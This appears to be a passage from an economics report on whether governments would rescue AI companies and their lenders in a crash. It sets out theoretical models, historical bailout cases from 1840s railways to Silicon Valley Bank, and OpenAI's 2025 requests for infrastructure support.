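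The model differs most from the AI industry in what a rescue would save. The banks in the model have good projects that need one more round of cash. A half-finished campus with a reliable tenant fits that description if its construction lender has panicked, but a finished campus that nobody wants to rent does not, because new money would only postpone the loss. Leases of 15 or 20 years also make the AI industry less prone to sudden runs than banks that have to renew their borrowing every few weeks, although developers with short construction loans face a risk closer to that of the banks.

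Farhi and Tirole also assume that a bank's managers are indispensable, so an outsider has no advantage in taking over a troubled bank. This makes a rescue more attractive than a sale. The assumption fits data centres poorly, since another cloud company can run them, but it fits AI developers better because their researchers can resign as soon as the company files for bankruptcy.

The survivors in the *Too many to fail* model, which can buy failed firms' assets, are easier to find in AI than in banking, at least at first. The hyperscalers could buy a bankrupt rival's campus instead of building one. But if they all lose interest at once, the buyers' available cash can limit the price. *Cash in the market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*, by Acharya and Yorulmazer, describes this effect. Suppose five campuses would each be worth $10 billion to a qualified operator, but the qualified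 buyers have only $30 billion between them. They can't pay more than an average of $6 billion each for all five. Some campuses may go to outsiders who have cash but will use them less well.

Even so, AI companies lack the feature of banks that most frightens governments, which is holding money that customers need the next morning. Jason Furman, a former White House economist who advises OpenAI part-time, told TechStory that AI firms are "not banks" and "not too big to fail". His tie to OpenAI could bias him in either direction, since the company would benefit from a rescue but also from not looking as if it needs one. His argument is sound for OpenAI's customers, who could switch to a rival, but it doesn't cover the insurers and funds that have lent against the rent OpenAI pays.

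### Booms that can make sense for investors

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which years of heavy investment end in a crash even though investors are sensible. While only a few companies use a new technology, its failure would hardly affect anyone else. Investors can balance the risk with other holdings, so they accept a modest return and pay high prices. If the technology does well enough for the whole economy to adopt it, investors can no longer avoid its risks by owning something else, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the same expected profits.

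For example, suppose investors expect a share to pay $100 in ten years. If they want a 5% annual return, the share is worth $61 today. Good news then raises the expected payment to $130, but investors now want 12% a year. The share falls by about a third, to $42, even though the technology is succeeding. Pástor and Veronesi stress that such bubbles are visible only afterwards, because nobody knows beforehand whether the economy will adopt the technology.

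Gutierrez and Ready (2026) recently challenged this explanation in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. They reran the original model and found that the bubble in share prices depends on a convenient assumption that the decision whether to adopt the technology across the economy is made on one fixed date. As that date approaches, a little good news can move adoption from unlikely to almost certain, and the required return jumps. If companies can adopt whenever they like, the required return rises gradually and good news about profits outweighs the increase. Across 16 combinations of assumptions, they found a bubble every time with a fixed date and never when companies could choose the date.

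They also compared share prices with profits. If the theory were right, dot-com shares should have fallen while profits were still improving, but the two fell together. From October 2022 to December 2025, AI shares and the profitability of AI companies rose together, even though about 70% of firms were already using AI. The data end before the falls of July and October 2026, but Alphabet's October drop followed disappointing results, which doesn't fit the theory either.

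Gutierrez and Ready leave standing an older argument by Pástor and Veronesi that needs no change in the required return. Uncertainty about growth can itself justify a high price. Take a share that will pay $1 next year, with payments that grow at a constant rate g for ever, and investors who want a 10% return. Its value is

1 / (0.10 − g)

If growth, g, is certain to be 5%, the share is worth $20. If g is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth either $12.50 or $50, which averages $31.25. If investors then learn that growth will be 2%, the price falls by 60%, even though nobody made a mistake and a 60% rise had been equally likely.

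In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI spending. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and were on course to spend about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter ask how large a productivity boom would justify such spending, then allow a 50% chance of another boom of that size in each of two years. In their scenarios, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030. If the two years are independent, there is a one-in-four chance that neither brings a further boom, so firms could be disappointed even if they were right to invest.

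But the calculation assumes that the firms know what they are doing, so it can't be evidence that they do. Wachter and Wachter also warn that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion, which looks too severe for Google or Microsoft because both have large incomes from other businesses.

A boom can leave something useful behind even if prices were too high. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, optimism raises share prices, which pays for investment. If the optimism lasts long enough, the economy crosses a threshold beyond which it can support the larger stock of capital without the optimism. Share prices then fall, but the capital stays, and workers earn more than before. If the correction comes too early, the economy returns to where it started. AI chips lose value quickly, so a boom in AI has less time to cross such a threshold than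 a boom in railways had. A government could use the model to argue for propping up the boom a little longer, but it would have no easy way to know how much longer was enough.

### Booms that waste resources

Each AI company can behave sensibly while the industry as a whole spends far too much. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, treats AI as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. A company that builds more improves its own chances of winning partly by reducing its rivals' chances, and society gains nothing from this shift in the odds.

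A textbook contest, simpler than the one in the working paper, shows the effect. Four companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With n companies and a prize of V, each spends

V(n − 1) / n²

or $18.75 billion here. Each has a 25% chance of winning $100 billion, so it expects to come out $6.25 billion ahead and is right to enter. Together they spend $75 billion. If $50 billion of capacity would have served the market, they have spent 1.5 times what was needed, and three of the four have lost their stake.

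*The AI investment race* also estimates investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, using company accounts and disclosed deals. The estimate rises to about three times if customers' demand responds less to price, because extra capacity then adds little use. On Baker's figure of nearly $1 trillion a year in AI investment, between about $330 billion and $670 billion a year would be excess. The range is wide because it depends heavily on an assumption about demand that nobody can yet check.

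Debt makes the end of the investment race worse because, when revenue falls short of expectations, indebted companies have to sell specialised hardware to buyers who are short of money themselves. *The AI investment race* finds that larger booms end in deeper busts, and that one company's failure can spread to others through its financial links, especially when the network is concentrated.

Expecting a rescue would make companies race harder. If each of the four companies expected to recover half its money after losing, its $18.75 billion bid would have an expected cost of about $11.7 billion, so all four would bid more for the same prize.

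Both kinds of model can describe AI, because they concern different parts of it. High share prices may fairly reflect uncertainty while data-centre developers build too much. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that the AI industry has many layers, from chips and power to applications, and that the risk of a bubble can arise in just one. Overbuilding with borrowed money is the more likely cause of a rescue, because it leaves lenders with bad loans.

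### Rivalry with China and data centres that outlive their owners

Strategic rivalry changes the government's side of the two-stage game. If officials believe that an AI company helps the United States stay ahead of China, its failure costs them something beyond the damage to lenders and suppliers. The condition for a rescue becomes

D(e) + S > C

where S is the strategic value that would be lost. In the earlier example the government refused to help a company that had kept to itself, because its failure would cost others only $1 billion and a rescue $4 billion. If officials put the strategic loss at more than $3 billion, they rescue it anyway. A strategic company doesn't need to entangle itself with banks.

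S is also much easier to exaggerate than D, because nobody can reliably estimate what a few months' lead over China is worth, whereas an accountant can estimate what an insurer would lose on a loan. Companies therefore have good reason to describe themselves as strategic. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal backstop in 2025, part of the case was the need to keep America's technological lead over China, according to Sherer.

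S depends on how much capability disappears when a company fails, which may be very little for data centres. Suppose a campus cost $10 billion to build and carries $8 billion of debt at 10% interest. It brings in $1.2 billion of revenue a year and spends $500 million on electricity and staff. The remaining $700 million doesn't cover the $800 million of interest, so the owner defaults. A buyer who pays $5 billion for the campus would earn 14% a year before replacing any chips, and so would have good reason to keep the same machines running.

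Switching the campus off would make sense only if its income fell below $500 million. Its customers would then value the computing at less than the cost of the electricity and staff, and a rescue would pay to keep open a campus without enough demand to justify running it. A bank is different because its business depends on trust and can collapse in a weekend.

The argument is weaker for half-built campuses, which need more money before they can earn anything. It is weaker still for AI developers, because their trained models survive bankruptcy but the people who would build the next ones may leave. If those people joined other American companies, the country would lose less than the developer would.

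For a government worried about China, future construction is a harder problem than existing campuses, which would keep running after a crash. Lenders who had just lost money might refuse to finance new campuses for years. Repaying them would be an expensive solution, since most of the money would cover past mistakes. The government could instead order computing for its own use or lend to new projects. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) counts favourable loans and contracts for a critical industry as a form of moral hazard too, because companies that expect them have less reason to be careful. But this kind of support can leave the original shareholders and lenders with their losses.

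That paper, which is mainly about accidents caused by AI, points to a case in which rivalry might not lead to a rescue. If a disaster on the scale of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident set off the crash, the public might demand restrictions on the industry, and politicians would find it hard to offer money at the same time. They would be freer to help if the crash began with disappointing profits.

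## History: which investment busts were rescued and which were not

The British government let investors take their losses after railways overbuilt in the 1840s, and the US government did the same after telecom companies overbuilt in the late 1990s. In 2008 and 2009 the US government rescued banks, an insurer and two car makers. It also helped corporate borrowers in 2020 and bank depositors in 2023.

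| Case | What was overbuilt | Who was owed money | What the state did | Shareholders | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Railway lines | Few lenders; most of the money came from shares | Let the Bank of England lend more freely | Lost 64% on average | None |
| US telecoms, 2000–2002 | Fibre-optic networks | Bond funds, insurers and banks | Cut interest rates for everyone | Many lost everything | None from a rescue |
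| Banks, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Housing | Bondholders worldwide, depositors | Bought shares and guaranteed debt | Nearly wiped out at Fannie and Freddie; diluted at large banks | A profit or a large loss, depending on the method |
| AIG, 2008 | Housing, through insurance on mortgage securities | Large banks | Committed $182 billion | Lost most of their stake | Cash gain of $22.7 billion |
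| General Motors and Chrysler, 2009 | Car factories | Bondholders, banks, retired workers | Spent $62 billion, most of it on the new companies | Lost everything | Cash loss of about $12 billion |
| Corporate bonds, 2020 | Nothing in particular | Bond funds, insurers | Offered $750 billion, bought $14 billion | Kept their shares | Small cash gain |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Nothing; its bonds had lost value | Depositors, mainly technology firms | Guaranteed every deposit | Lost everything | Charged to other banks |

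### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's early railways made large profits, and between 1843 and 1845 their share prices roughly doubled. According to UK Parliament's *Fire and steam*, Parliament authorised 8,590 miles of line in 1845–7. The country had about 2,500 miles in service at the time. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* estimates that railway investment peaked at 7% of GDP. That is more than twice AI investment's current share of US GDP.

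The new lines cost more than their promoters had promised and earned less. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, reports that investors expected to pay £20,000 for a mile of railway and to collect £2,000 a year from it. Costs were 50% to 100% higher, and most new lines took in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. Their yearly revenue was therefore 2.5% to 5% of the cost, before paying for coal and staff, instead of the expected 10%. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Odlyzko puts most of the blame on overbuilding, because honest, well-run companies did badly too. Many people blamed fraud, and the best-known railway chairman, George Hudson, had stolen from his shareholders.

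The railway bust could hurt few lenders, because companies could generally borrow only about a quarter of their capital. Shareholders supplied the rest in instalments, which gave them a kind of debt of their own. Someone might put down £5 towards a £50 share and owe the other £45 as construction went on. If the fully paid share turned out to be worth £40, the buyer had lost £10 after paying only £5. Most shareholders could judge the risk. Campbell and Turner's *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* found very few naive investors in the shareholder records. The Brontë sisters were among the exceptions, having put most of a small inheritance into one of Hudson's lines.

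The state did act in 1847, but to stop a banking panic. Failed harvests had forced Britain to pay for food imports in gold. Then grain prices dropped, and more than fifty corn merchants failed in August and September, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics. Several banks closed in October. The Bank of England was running out of notes to lend, because an 1844 law allowed it to issue only £14 million beyond its gold. On 25 October the government wrote to the Bank permitting it to break the limit. The panic ended so quickly that the Bank never had to, according to *The ghost of crises past, present and future* (Huang and Thomas, 2016). The government had also insisted that the Bank should not profit in the long run from its extra lending, but Huang and Thomas found no evidence that the Bank ever handed over any profit.

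This backstop cost taxpayers nothing and did little for railway investors, whose shares kept falling for two more years, but the trains kept running. From 1844 to 1850 the network nearly tripled in length, and its total revenue rose by about 87% by Odlyzko's figures, so passengers and freight were using the new track even though it was a bad investment.

The losses made it harder to finance new lines. *Railway mania of the 1860s* sums up the mood in 1860 as "Everybody wanted railways. Nobody wanted to invest in railways." But another building boom followed within a few years, without the state compensating anyone for the earlier losses.

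### US telecoms around 2000

The telecom boom began in 1997, after new technology and a change in the law opened the industry to competition. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, stress how uncertain forecasts of the industry's future became and how wrong they proved. Companies laid fibre-optic cable for traffic that took years to arrive. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

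Telecom companies, unlike the railways, had borrowed heavily. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, written during the bust, put their debt at $650 billion, or about 6% of US GDP at the time. Publicly traded AI debt is now about 3% of GDP, not counting private loans.

Lenders to telecom and other communications companies recovered very little. These companies accounted for more than half of the record $96.9 billion of high-yield bonds that defaulted in 2002, according to *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* (Altman and Bana, 2003). Holders of their bonds got back an average of 16.6 cents on the dollar, so they lost about $42 billion in one year on high-yield bonds alone.

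The largest failure was WorldCom, a long-distance and internet carrier with about $30 billion of bonds. Rating agencies still considered those bonds investment-grade a few months before the default, so cautious funds held them too. WorldCom had also reported fraudulent profits. Altman and Bana think it failed because it lost the credibility it needed to refinance its debts. That could also happen to an honest company if its lenders stopped believing its forecasts.

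No government rescue came, and the bond market did not freeze. Altman and Bana describe its decline as "orderly with little panic". WorldCom kept carrying calls and data during its bankruptcy, helped by a $2 billion loan from private lenders, and later became part of Verizon. Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars on undersea cables, sold a 61.5% stake to a Singaporean company for $250 million. At those prices, the new owners could make money from the networks even though the previous owners had been ruined.

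Small companies often left less behind. PBS's *Boom and Bust* shows the auction of property from Winstar, a bankrupt high-speed internet provider, where one lot sold for $1,100.

### What lower interest rates did for the telecoms

The Federal Reserve responded to the slowdown by cutting its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and then to 1% by June 2003. By the first cut, in January 2001, the Nasdaq had already lost more than half its value, and it then lost about half of what was left. Telecom defaults reached a record in 2002, after most of the cuts.

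Cheaper credit couldn't save a company whose customers paid too little to cover its costs, but it helped people buy houses and cars, which kept the recession short. Output fell by less than 1%, although unemployment rose from about 4% to 6.3%, continuing to rise well after the recession ended.

These rate cuts are the best precedent for a response to an AI bust that supports the economy without rescuing the industry. John Taylor, the economist known for a rule for setting interest rates, later argued that the Federal Reserve kept rates too low for too long and so contributed to the housing boom. Ben Bernanke, who became the Fed's chairman in 2006, put more of the blame on lax mortgage lending and savings flowing in from abroad. If Taylor is right, the public bore part of the cost of the telecom bust in the 2008 financial crisis.

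### Why credit makes a crash more damaging

The fall in share prices in 2000 did far less damage than the fall in house prices in 2008. *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), by Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, tests whether credit explains such differences, using about 140 years of data from 17 countries.

They first needed a definition of a bubble that did not depend on hindsight about technology or human folly. A boom counted if two things happened:

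1. Share or house prices, after inflation, rose more than one standard deviation above their long-run trend in that country. The standard deviation measures how far prices usually stray from the trend.
2. Prices then fell by more than 15% within three years.

They next compared what happened to GDP per person in the five years after the economy peaked. In simplified form, they estimated

change in GDP after h years = a + b × L + c × H + other factors

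where L is 1 if a bubble came with below-average credit growth, and H is 1 if it came with above-average credit growth. The numbers b and c measure how much worse the recession was than one without a bubble. They estimated separate effects for shares and houses, and repeated the calculation for each year from 1 to 5.

Bubbles with rapid credit growth led to deeper recessions and slower recoveries, and credit-fuelled house-price bubbles did the most damage. When credit had grown slowly, a crash in share prices worsened an ordinary recession much less. Rapid credit growth also made a financial crisis more likely.

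The study supports the Bank of England's view that an AI crash becomes more dangerous as AI companies borrow more. But it measures credit by bank lending, and much of the money for AI comes from bonds and private credit funds. The results therefore can't show whether $100 billion of AI debt does as much harm when insurers or funds hold it as when banks do. Telecom companies also borrowed heavily through bonds, and their defaults did not bring down the banks. The results are averages over a fairly small number of crashes, and countries with reckless lending may have had other weaknesses that made their recessions worse.

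### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

By 2008 American lenders had financed too many houses at prices borrowers could not afford. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies with close ties to the government, bore the risk of default on more than $5 trillion of mortgages. The government took control of them that September and eventually put $187 billion into them.

A week after that takeover, it let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail. The next day the Federal Reserve lent AIG, a large insurer, up to $85 billion in return for a 79.9% stake. AIG had promised to cover banks' losses on mortgage securities, so its failure would have left the banks with those losses. The commitment grew to $182 billion. By the end of 2012 the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had recovered all they had paid out, plus $22.7 billion.

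In October 2008 Congress authorised the Treasury to buy or insure up to $700 billion of troubled assets under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The Treasury instead used most of what it spent to buy shares in financial companies. It invested about $245 billion in banks and recovered about $275 billion. JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo received $25 billion each, and their shareholders kept their shares.

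The car makers came next. US car sales fell from 16 million in 2007 to just over 10 million in 2009, which left them with far too many factories. The Senate blocked a rescue bill in December 2008, but the Bush administration lent the companies TARP money eight days later. So even if Congress votes against a bailout, the government may still provide one if it already has money it can redirect.

General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009 with $173 billion of debts and $82 billion of assets. The government financed a new company that took over the factories worth keeping. The old shareholders got nothing, and bondholders exchanged about $27 billion of debt for a tenth of the new company plus rights to buy more. Chrysler's main lenders recovered 29 cents on the dollar.

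| Company | Treasury paid | Treasury recovered | Cash result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | $49.5 billion | $39.0 billion | −$10.5 billion |
| Chrysler | $12.5 billion | $11.2 billion | −$1.3 billion |
| GMAC, which financed car buyers and dealers | $17.2 billion | $19.6 billion | +$2.4 billion |

Governments could rescue an AI company in the same way. Public money would keep the business operating, while its shareholders lost everything and its lenders took heavy losses. The companies' defenders and critics could still disagree about the result, because the industry would have survived but the public would have lost billions.

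### Did taxpayers lose money in 2008?

Politicians and journalists have given very different accounts of what the financial crisis bailouts cost. Barack Obama said in 2012 that the government had got back "every dime used to rescue the banks". A guest article in Forbes listed $16.8 trillion of commitments. In *The financial crisis bailouts*, the economist Deborah Lucas (2019) argues that neither approach measures the cost, which she estimates at $498 billion. The published version, *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts*, puts that at 3.5% of 2009 GDP.

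Lucas asks how much the government's help was worth on the day it was given. Take a simple case, with invented numbers, in which the Treasury buys $100 of shares in a struggling bank:

1. There is an 80% chance that the bank recovers and pays $110 a year later, and a 20% chance that the Treasury gets only $20. The average payment is $92.
2. Private investors in the middle of a crisis would demand a 15% return for that risk, so they would pay only $92 / 1.15, or $80.
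3. The Treasury has paid $100 for something worth $80. The fair-value cost is $20.

If the bank recovers, the cash accounts show a $10 profit. The purchase still included a $20 subsidy, because nobody knew that day that the bank would survive. Similarly, a homeowner who is undercharged for fire insurance receives something valuable even if the house never burns down.

Most official US budget figures fall between the two. They include the chance of failure but discount future payments at the government's low borrowing rate. At 2%, the shares in the example would be worth $90 and the cost would be about $10. Lucas objects that taxpayers still bear the risk when the government borrows at a low rate, because they have to make up any shortfall.

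The method changes the result most for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

| When and how the cost is counted | Result for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
|---|---|
| In 2006, as the expected cost of any rescue over the next ten years | About $8 billion cost |
| Around the time of the rescue, at fair value | $311 billion cost |
| In 2014, by adding up cash paid and received | $58 billion profit |

All three can be correct. In 2006 a collapse looked unlikely, so the expected cost was small. During the rescue, nobody knew how far house prices would fall. By 2014 they had recovered, and the government had collected $245 billion in dividends on the $187 billion it had put in. The companies had to draw money from the Treasury to pay it some of the early dividends.

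Lucas built the $498 billion from separate estimates, several of them by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

| Programme | Fair-value cost | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | $311 billion | Forecast mortgage losses, valued at rates private lenders charged |
| TARP | $90 billion | $64 billion on the first $248 billion spent, and the same rate on an assumed $100 billion more |
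| Federal Housing Administration mortgage guarantees | $60 billion | 3.5% of $322 billion of older guarantees and 6% of $800 billion of new ones, plus $1 billion for wider lending powers |
| Federal Reserve emergency lending | $21 billion | CBO's valuation of the lending terms |
| Wider deposit insurance | $10 billion | Losses that surviving banks might fail to repay |
| Small-business lending fund | $6 billion | CBO's estimate before the fund began |

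The Federal Reserve put trillions of dollars at risk at a fair-value cost of only $21 billion, mainly because it lent for short periods, took plenty of collateral or lent on close to market terms. TARP money was also set aside to absorb the first losses on some of the Fed's riskier loans.

Even on a cash basis, the result depends on which transactions are counted. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve together made money on AIG, but CBO counts a TARP loss of about $15 billion on the company. TARP's accounts leave out shares that the Treasury acquired through the Federal Reserve's original loan and later sold for $17.6 billion. For TARP as a whole, Lucas gives a net cash loss of about $30 billion, mainly from AIG, the car makers and grants to prevent foreclosures. A tally in Kiowa County Press that includes only the financial companies shows a profit of $32.5 billion.

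Fair value can also mislead, because prices in a panic can be too low when investors who need cash sell to anyone who will buy. A government that can wait ten years may then get a bargain that private buyers couldn't afford, and fair value would record part of that bargain as a subsidy. Lucas replies that waiting carries risk too, and that recoveries fall short in the years when taxpayers can least afford the loss.

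The $498 billion also leaves out wider effects. Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales, whose work Lucas cites, estimated that the 2008 help for large banks raised the value of their shares and debt by $131 billion and cost taxpayers $25 billion to $47 billion. Preventing bankruptcies can create value as well as transfer it. But lenders who saw the rescue may have taken more risk afterwards, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

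Creditors gained most at the time, particularly holders of unsecured Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac debt. Foreign governments were among the large holders. The Wall Street Journal reported that China held $454 billion of long-term debt from US government-backed agencies in June 2009. Shareholders had benefited earlier, when the expectation of a rescue let the companies borrow cheaply. In an AI rescue designed similarly, bondholders and private credit funds would gain more than AI company founders on the day it was announced.

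### Corporate bonds in 2020

When the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, investors sold corporate bonds so fast that even healthy companies struggled to borrow. On 23 March the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds. It later set a limit of $750 billion, and the Treasury pledged $75 billion to cover losses.

Most of the programme's effect came from the promise of support. Credit spreads on investment-grade bonds peaked at about 4 percentage points on the day of the announcement and had fallen to about 2 by late May, when the Federal Reserve had bought very little. Its holdings peaked at about $14 billion, less than 2% of the limit, and it lent nothing directly to companies through the programme. It had sold everything by the end of August 2021, at a gain.

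In March, Boeing asked for $60 billion of public and private support for aircraft makers. At the end of April, it raised $25 billion from private bond investors and said it no longer planned to seek government money. Public support for the whole bond market had made it easier for the troubled company to borrow, and its shareholders gave up nothing to the government in return.

The cash accounts show no loss on this support. But in March 2020 nobody knew how long the pandemic would last, and a promise to buy $750 billion of bonds was worth a great deal to the companies that had issued them. Lucas (2024) argues in *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* that governments still underreport such costs, including the cost of pandemic loan guarantees.

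The 2020 bond programme would be the most useful precedent for AI companies, because hyperscalers and their suppliers already borrow in the same bond market. But the 2020 crisis came from a disease that no borrower could have prevented, and inflation was low at the time. Officials would find it harder to defend a similar programme for companies that had built too many data centres.

### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

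Silicon Valley Bank held about $175 billion of deposits, mostly from technology start-ups and the funds that backed them. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. They asked for another $100 billion the next morning, and regulators closed the bank.

Deposit insurance covered $250,000 per customer, but about 94% of the deposits were above the limit. The ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion. Over the weekend the government decided to protect all the deposits anyway, along with those at Signature Bank in New York, because it feared that customers would pull their money from other banks on Monday. The banks' shareholders and many of their bondholders got no protection.

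The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) estimated in November 2023 that covering the uninsured deposits at the two banks had cost $16.3 billion. It charged this amount to other banks with large uninsured deposits. By Lucas's definition, help that an industry fully repays is not a bailout, but the depositors were bailed out, because they had lent a bank far more than the insured limit and recovered everything. Other banks' customers and shareholders may have borne some of the cost through lower interest on savings or lower profits.

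The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans of up to a year against government-backed bonds, and counted the bonds at face value. A bank with a $100 bond that would sell for $85 could borrow $100. The loans peaked at nearly $170 billion, and banks had repaid them all by March 2025.

In 2022 the Nasdaq fell by a third, start-ups lost much of their value, and the government did nothing for the investors. A few months later, when many of those investors and their companies faced losses on bank deposits, the government rescued them within three days.

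### Do governments save banks and employers before technology investors?

Most of these cases fit that pattern. The railway and telecom investors got no rescue, while the companies and depositors that were rescued were important to the banking system, the mortgage market or employment. Two large failures, Lehman and WorldCom, fit less well. The government let Lehman fail although it was closely tied to other banks, and WorldCom had about 60,000 employees when it went bankrupt.

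General Motors employed about four times as many people as WorldCom, but the state of the credit market also mattered. WorldCom could borrow privately to keep operating in bankruptcy. In early 2009 hardly anyone would make such a loan on the scale General Motors needed, so an ordinary bankruptcy could have ended with closed factories. This suggests that asking whether private lenders would still finance a bankrupt AI company, or a buyer of its assets, is a more useful test than looking at its size or technology.

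The best counterexample, France Télécom, comes from the telecom bust itself. The company had borrowed heavily to buy other phone companies, including Orange, and owed nearly €70 billion by 2002. Its shares had fallen from €219 to less than €7. The French state, which owned more than half the company, offered it a €9 billion loan in December 2002. The company never drew on the loan, but the offer reassured lenders. The following spring the state bought €9 billion of the shares in a €15 billion sale. Bondholders got their money back, and the other shareholders kept their shares.

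One government refused to bear losses from the telecom boom, but France helped to cover them. The rescue of France Télécom is a clear exception to the claim that technology investors don't get rescued. It fits the claim about large employers, though, because the company was a national phone network with more than 200,000 employees. The state was also protecting its own investment.

A more recent American case weakens the pattern further. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the struggling chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded for chip factories and secure chips for the military. Intel's shareholders kept their shares. There was no financial panic, and Intel was not about to miss a debt payment, so the deal is weak evidence about who gets saved in a crash. But it shows that the US government will become a shareholder in a technology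 company it considers strategic.

The pattern rests on only five separate episodes, because the 2008 and 2009 rescues in the table all belong to one crisis and involved many of the same officials and much of the same money. Only two of the five were technology busts, and neither ended in a rescue. If governments rescued investors in half of all technology busts, there would still be a 25% chance of seeing two in a row without a rescue. If they rescued investors in 70% of them, the chance would be 9%.

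The railway case is also weaker evidence than the telecom one, because the British government of the 1840s was small and the Bank of England was a private company still learning how to handle a panic. The United States could have rescued its telecom companies in 2001 but chose not to. But its banks were healthy enough to keep lending, so that decision is a poor guide to what Washington would do if an AI bust had already damaged the lenders.

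## What AI companies have asked for and what officials have answered

OpenAI asked the US government to help finance AI infrastructure almost eight months before the argument about an AI bailout became public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said taxpayers should not rescue companies that fail, and the White House ruled out a bailout. A year later, the White House was discussing public ownership of AI companies, and President Trump was taking credit for the return of Nvidia's chief executive after Nvidia's share price fell.

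### OpenAI's letters and the "backstop"

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. Christopher Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs, wrote that data centres need a lot of capital, particularly when newcomers build them to compete with the hyperscalers. He supported loans, guarantees, tax credits, government orders for computing, and investment by a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund.

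In a second, more specific letter on 27 October, Lehane (2025) asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, data centres and grid equipment. He also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers of transformers, cables and raw materials, partly to counter Chinese subsidies.

On 5 November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could provide a guarantee to help companies finance data-centre chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly." Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) later quoted this exchange to Altman. Friar retracted the remark on LinkedIn the same day she made it, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*.

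Altman followed with a post on 6 November. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) quotes his statement that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. CIOL reports that he also suggested governments could build and own computing reserves for their own use.

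David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, ruled out a federal bailout the same day. He said the country had at least five major developers of leading models, so others would replace any that failed, WMBD Radio reported. A day later, unnamed officials said a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

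Altman's denial is consistent with the March letter only if the denial is read narrowly. OpenAI had not asked for a guarantee on its own data centres, but it had supported guarantees for AI infrastructure in general and would have been one of the main beneficiaries.

### Help with building and rescue after failure

| Request | Made | Who would benefit | When the public would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
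| Investment by a state fund | March 2025 | Builders of AI infrastructure | At the start |
| Government orders for computing | March 2025 | Builders of AI infrastructure | As it received the computing |
| Guarantees, loans and tax credits | March 2025 | Builders of AI infrastructure | At the start, or after a default |
| Wider use of the chip-factory tax credit | October 2025 | Owners of data centres; makers of servers and grid equipment | Once they had invested |
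| Grants, loans and guarantees | October 2025 | Makers of grid equipment and raw materials | At the start, or after a default |
| Guarantee for chip financing, since retracted | November 2025 | Buyers of data-centre chips and their lenders | After a default |

OpenAI was not in default or seeking a rescue when it made these requests. But if the government had adopted Friar's suggestion of a guarantee and the chip loans had gone bad, it would already have been committed to bailing out the lenders.

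The tax credit could cost more than the guarantee. It is worth 35% of the investment, so a $10 billion data centre would receive $3.5 billion whether or not it succeeded. In the earlier $10 billion example, the guarantee was expected to cost $1.2 billion. OpenAI said planned investment in the first six sites of Stargate, its largest data-centre programme, was more than $400 billion over three years. If all of that had qualified, the credit would have cost about $140 billion.

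Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres, but the company did not withdraw its request for the credit. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* noted at the time that OpenAI was still lobbying for subsidies.

### Senator Warren's questions

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and the White House science adviser on 18 November 2025. She asked whether officials had planned any explicit or implicit backstop, and whom they had met to discuss one (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The White House had not replied by late January, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

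One of her accusations went further than the evidence. She wrote that OpenAI wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a law for strengthening industries that matter to defence, to prop up its data-centre investments. The October letter proposed using the Act for manufacturers and raw materials. OpenAI would have gained from cheaper and faster supplies, but the money would have gone to other companies.

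In January, Warren asked Altman whether OpenAI still stood by the October letter and whether it would share any gains from public support with taxpayers. She also estimated that OpenAI's revenue would fall up to $300 billion short of the $1.4 trillion it had committed to spend over eight years. Her estimate used projected revenue of $1.1 trillion, with $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the five years after that.

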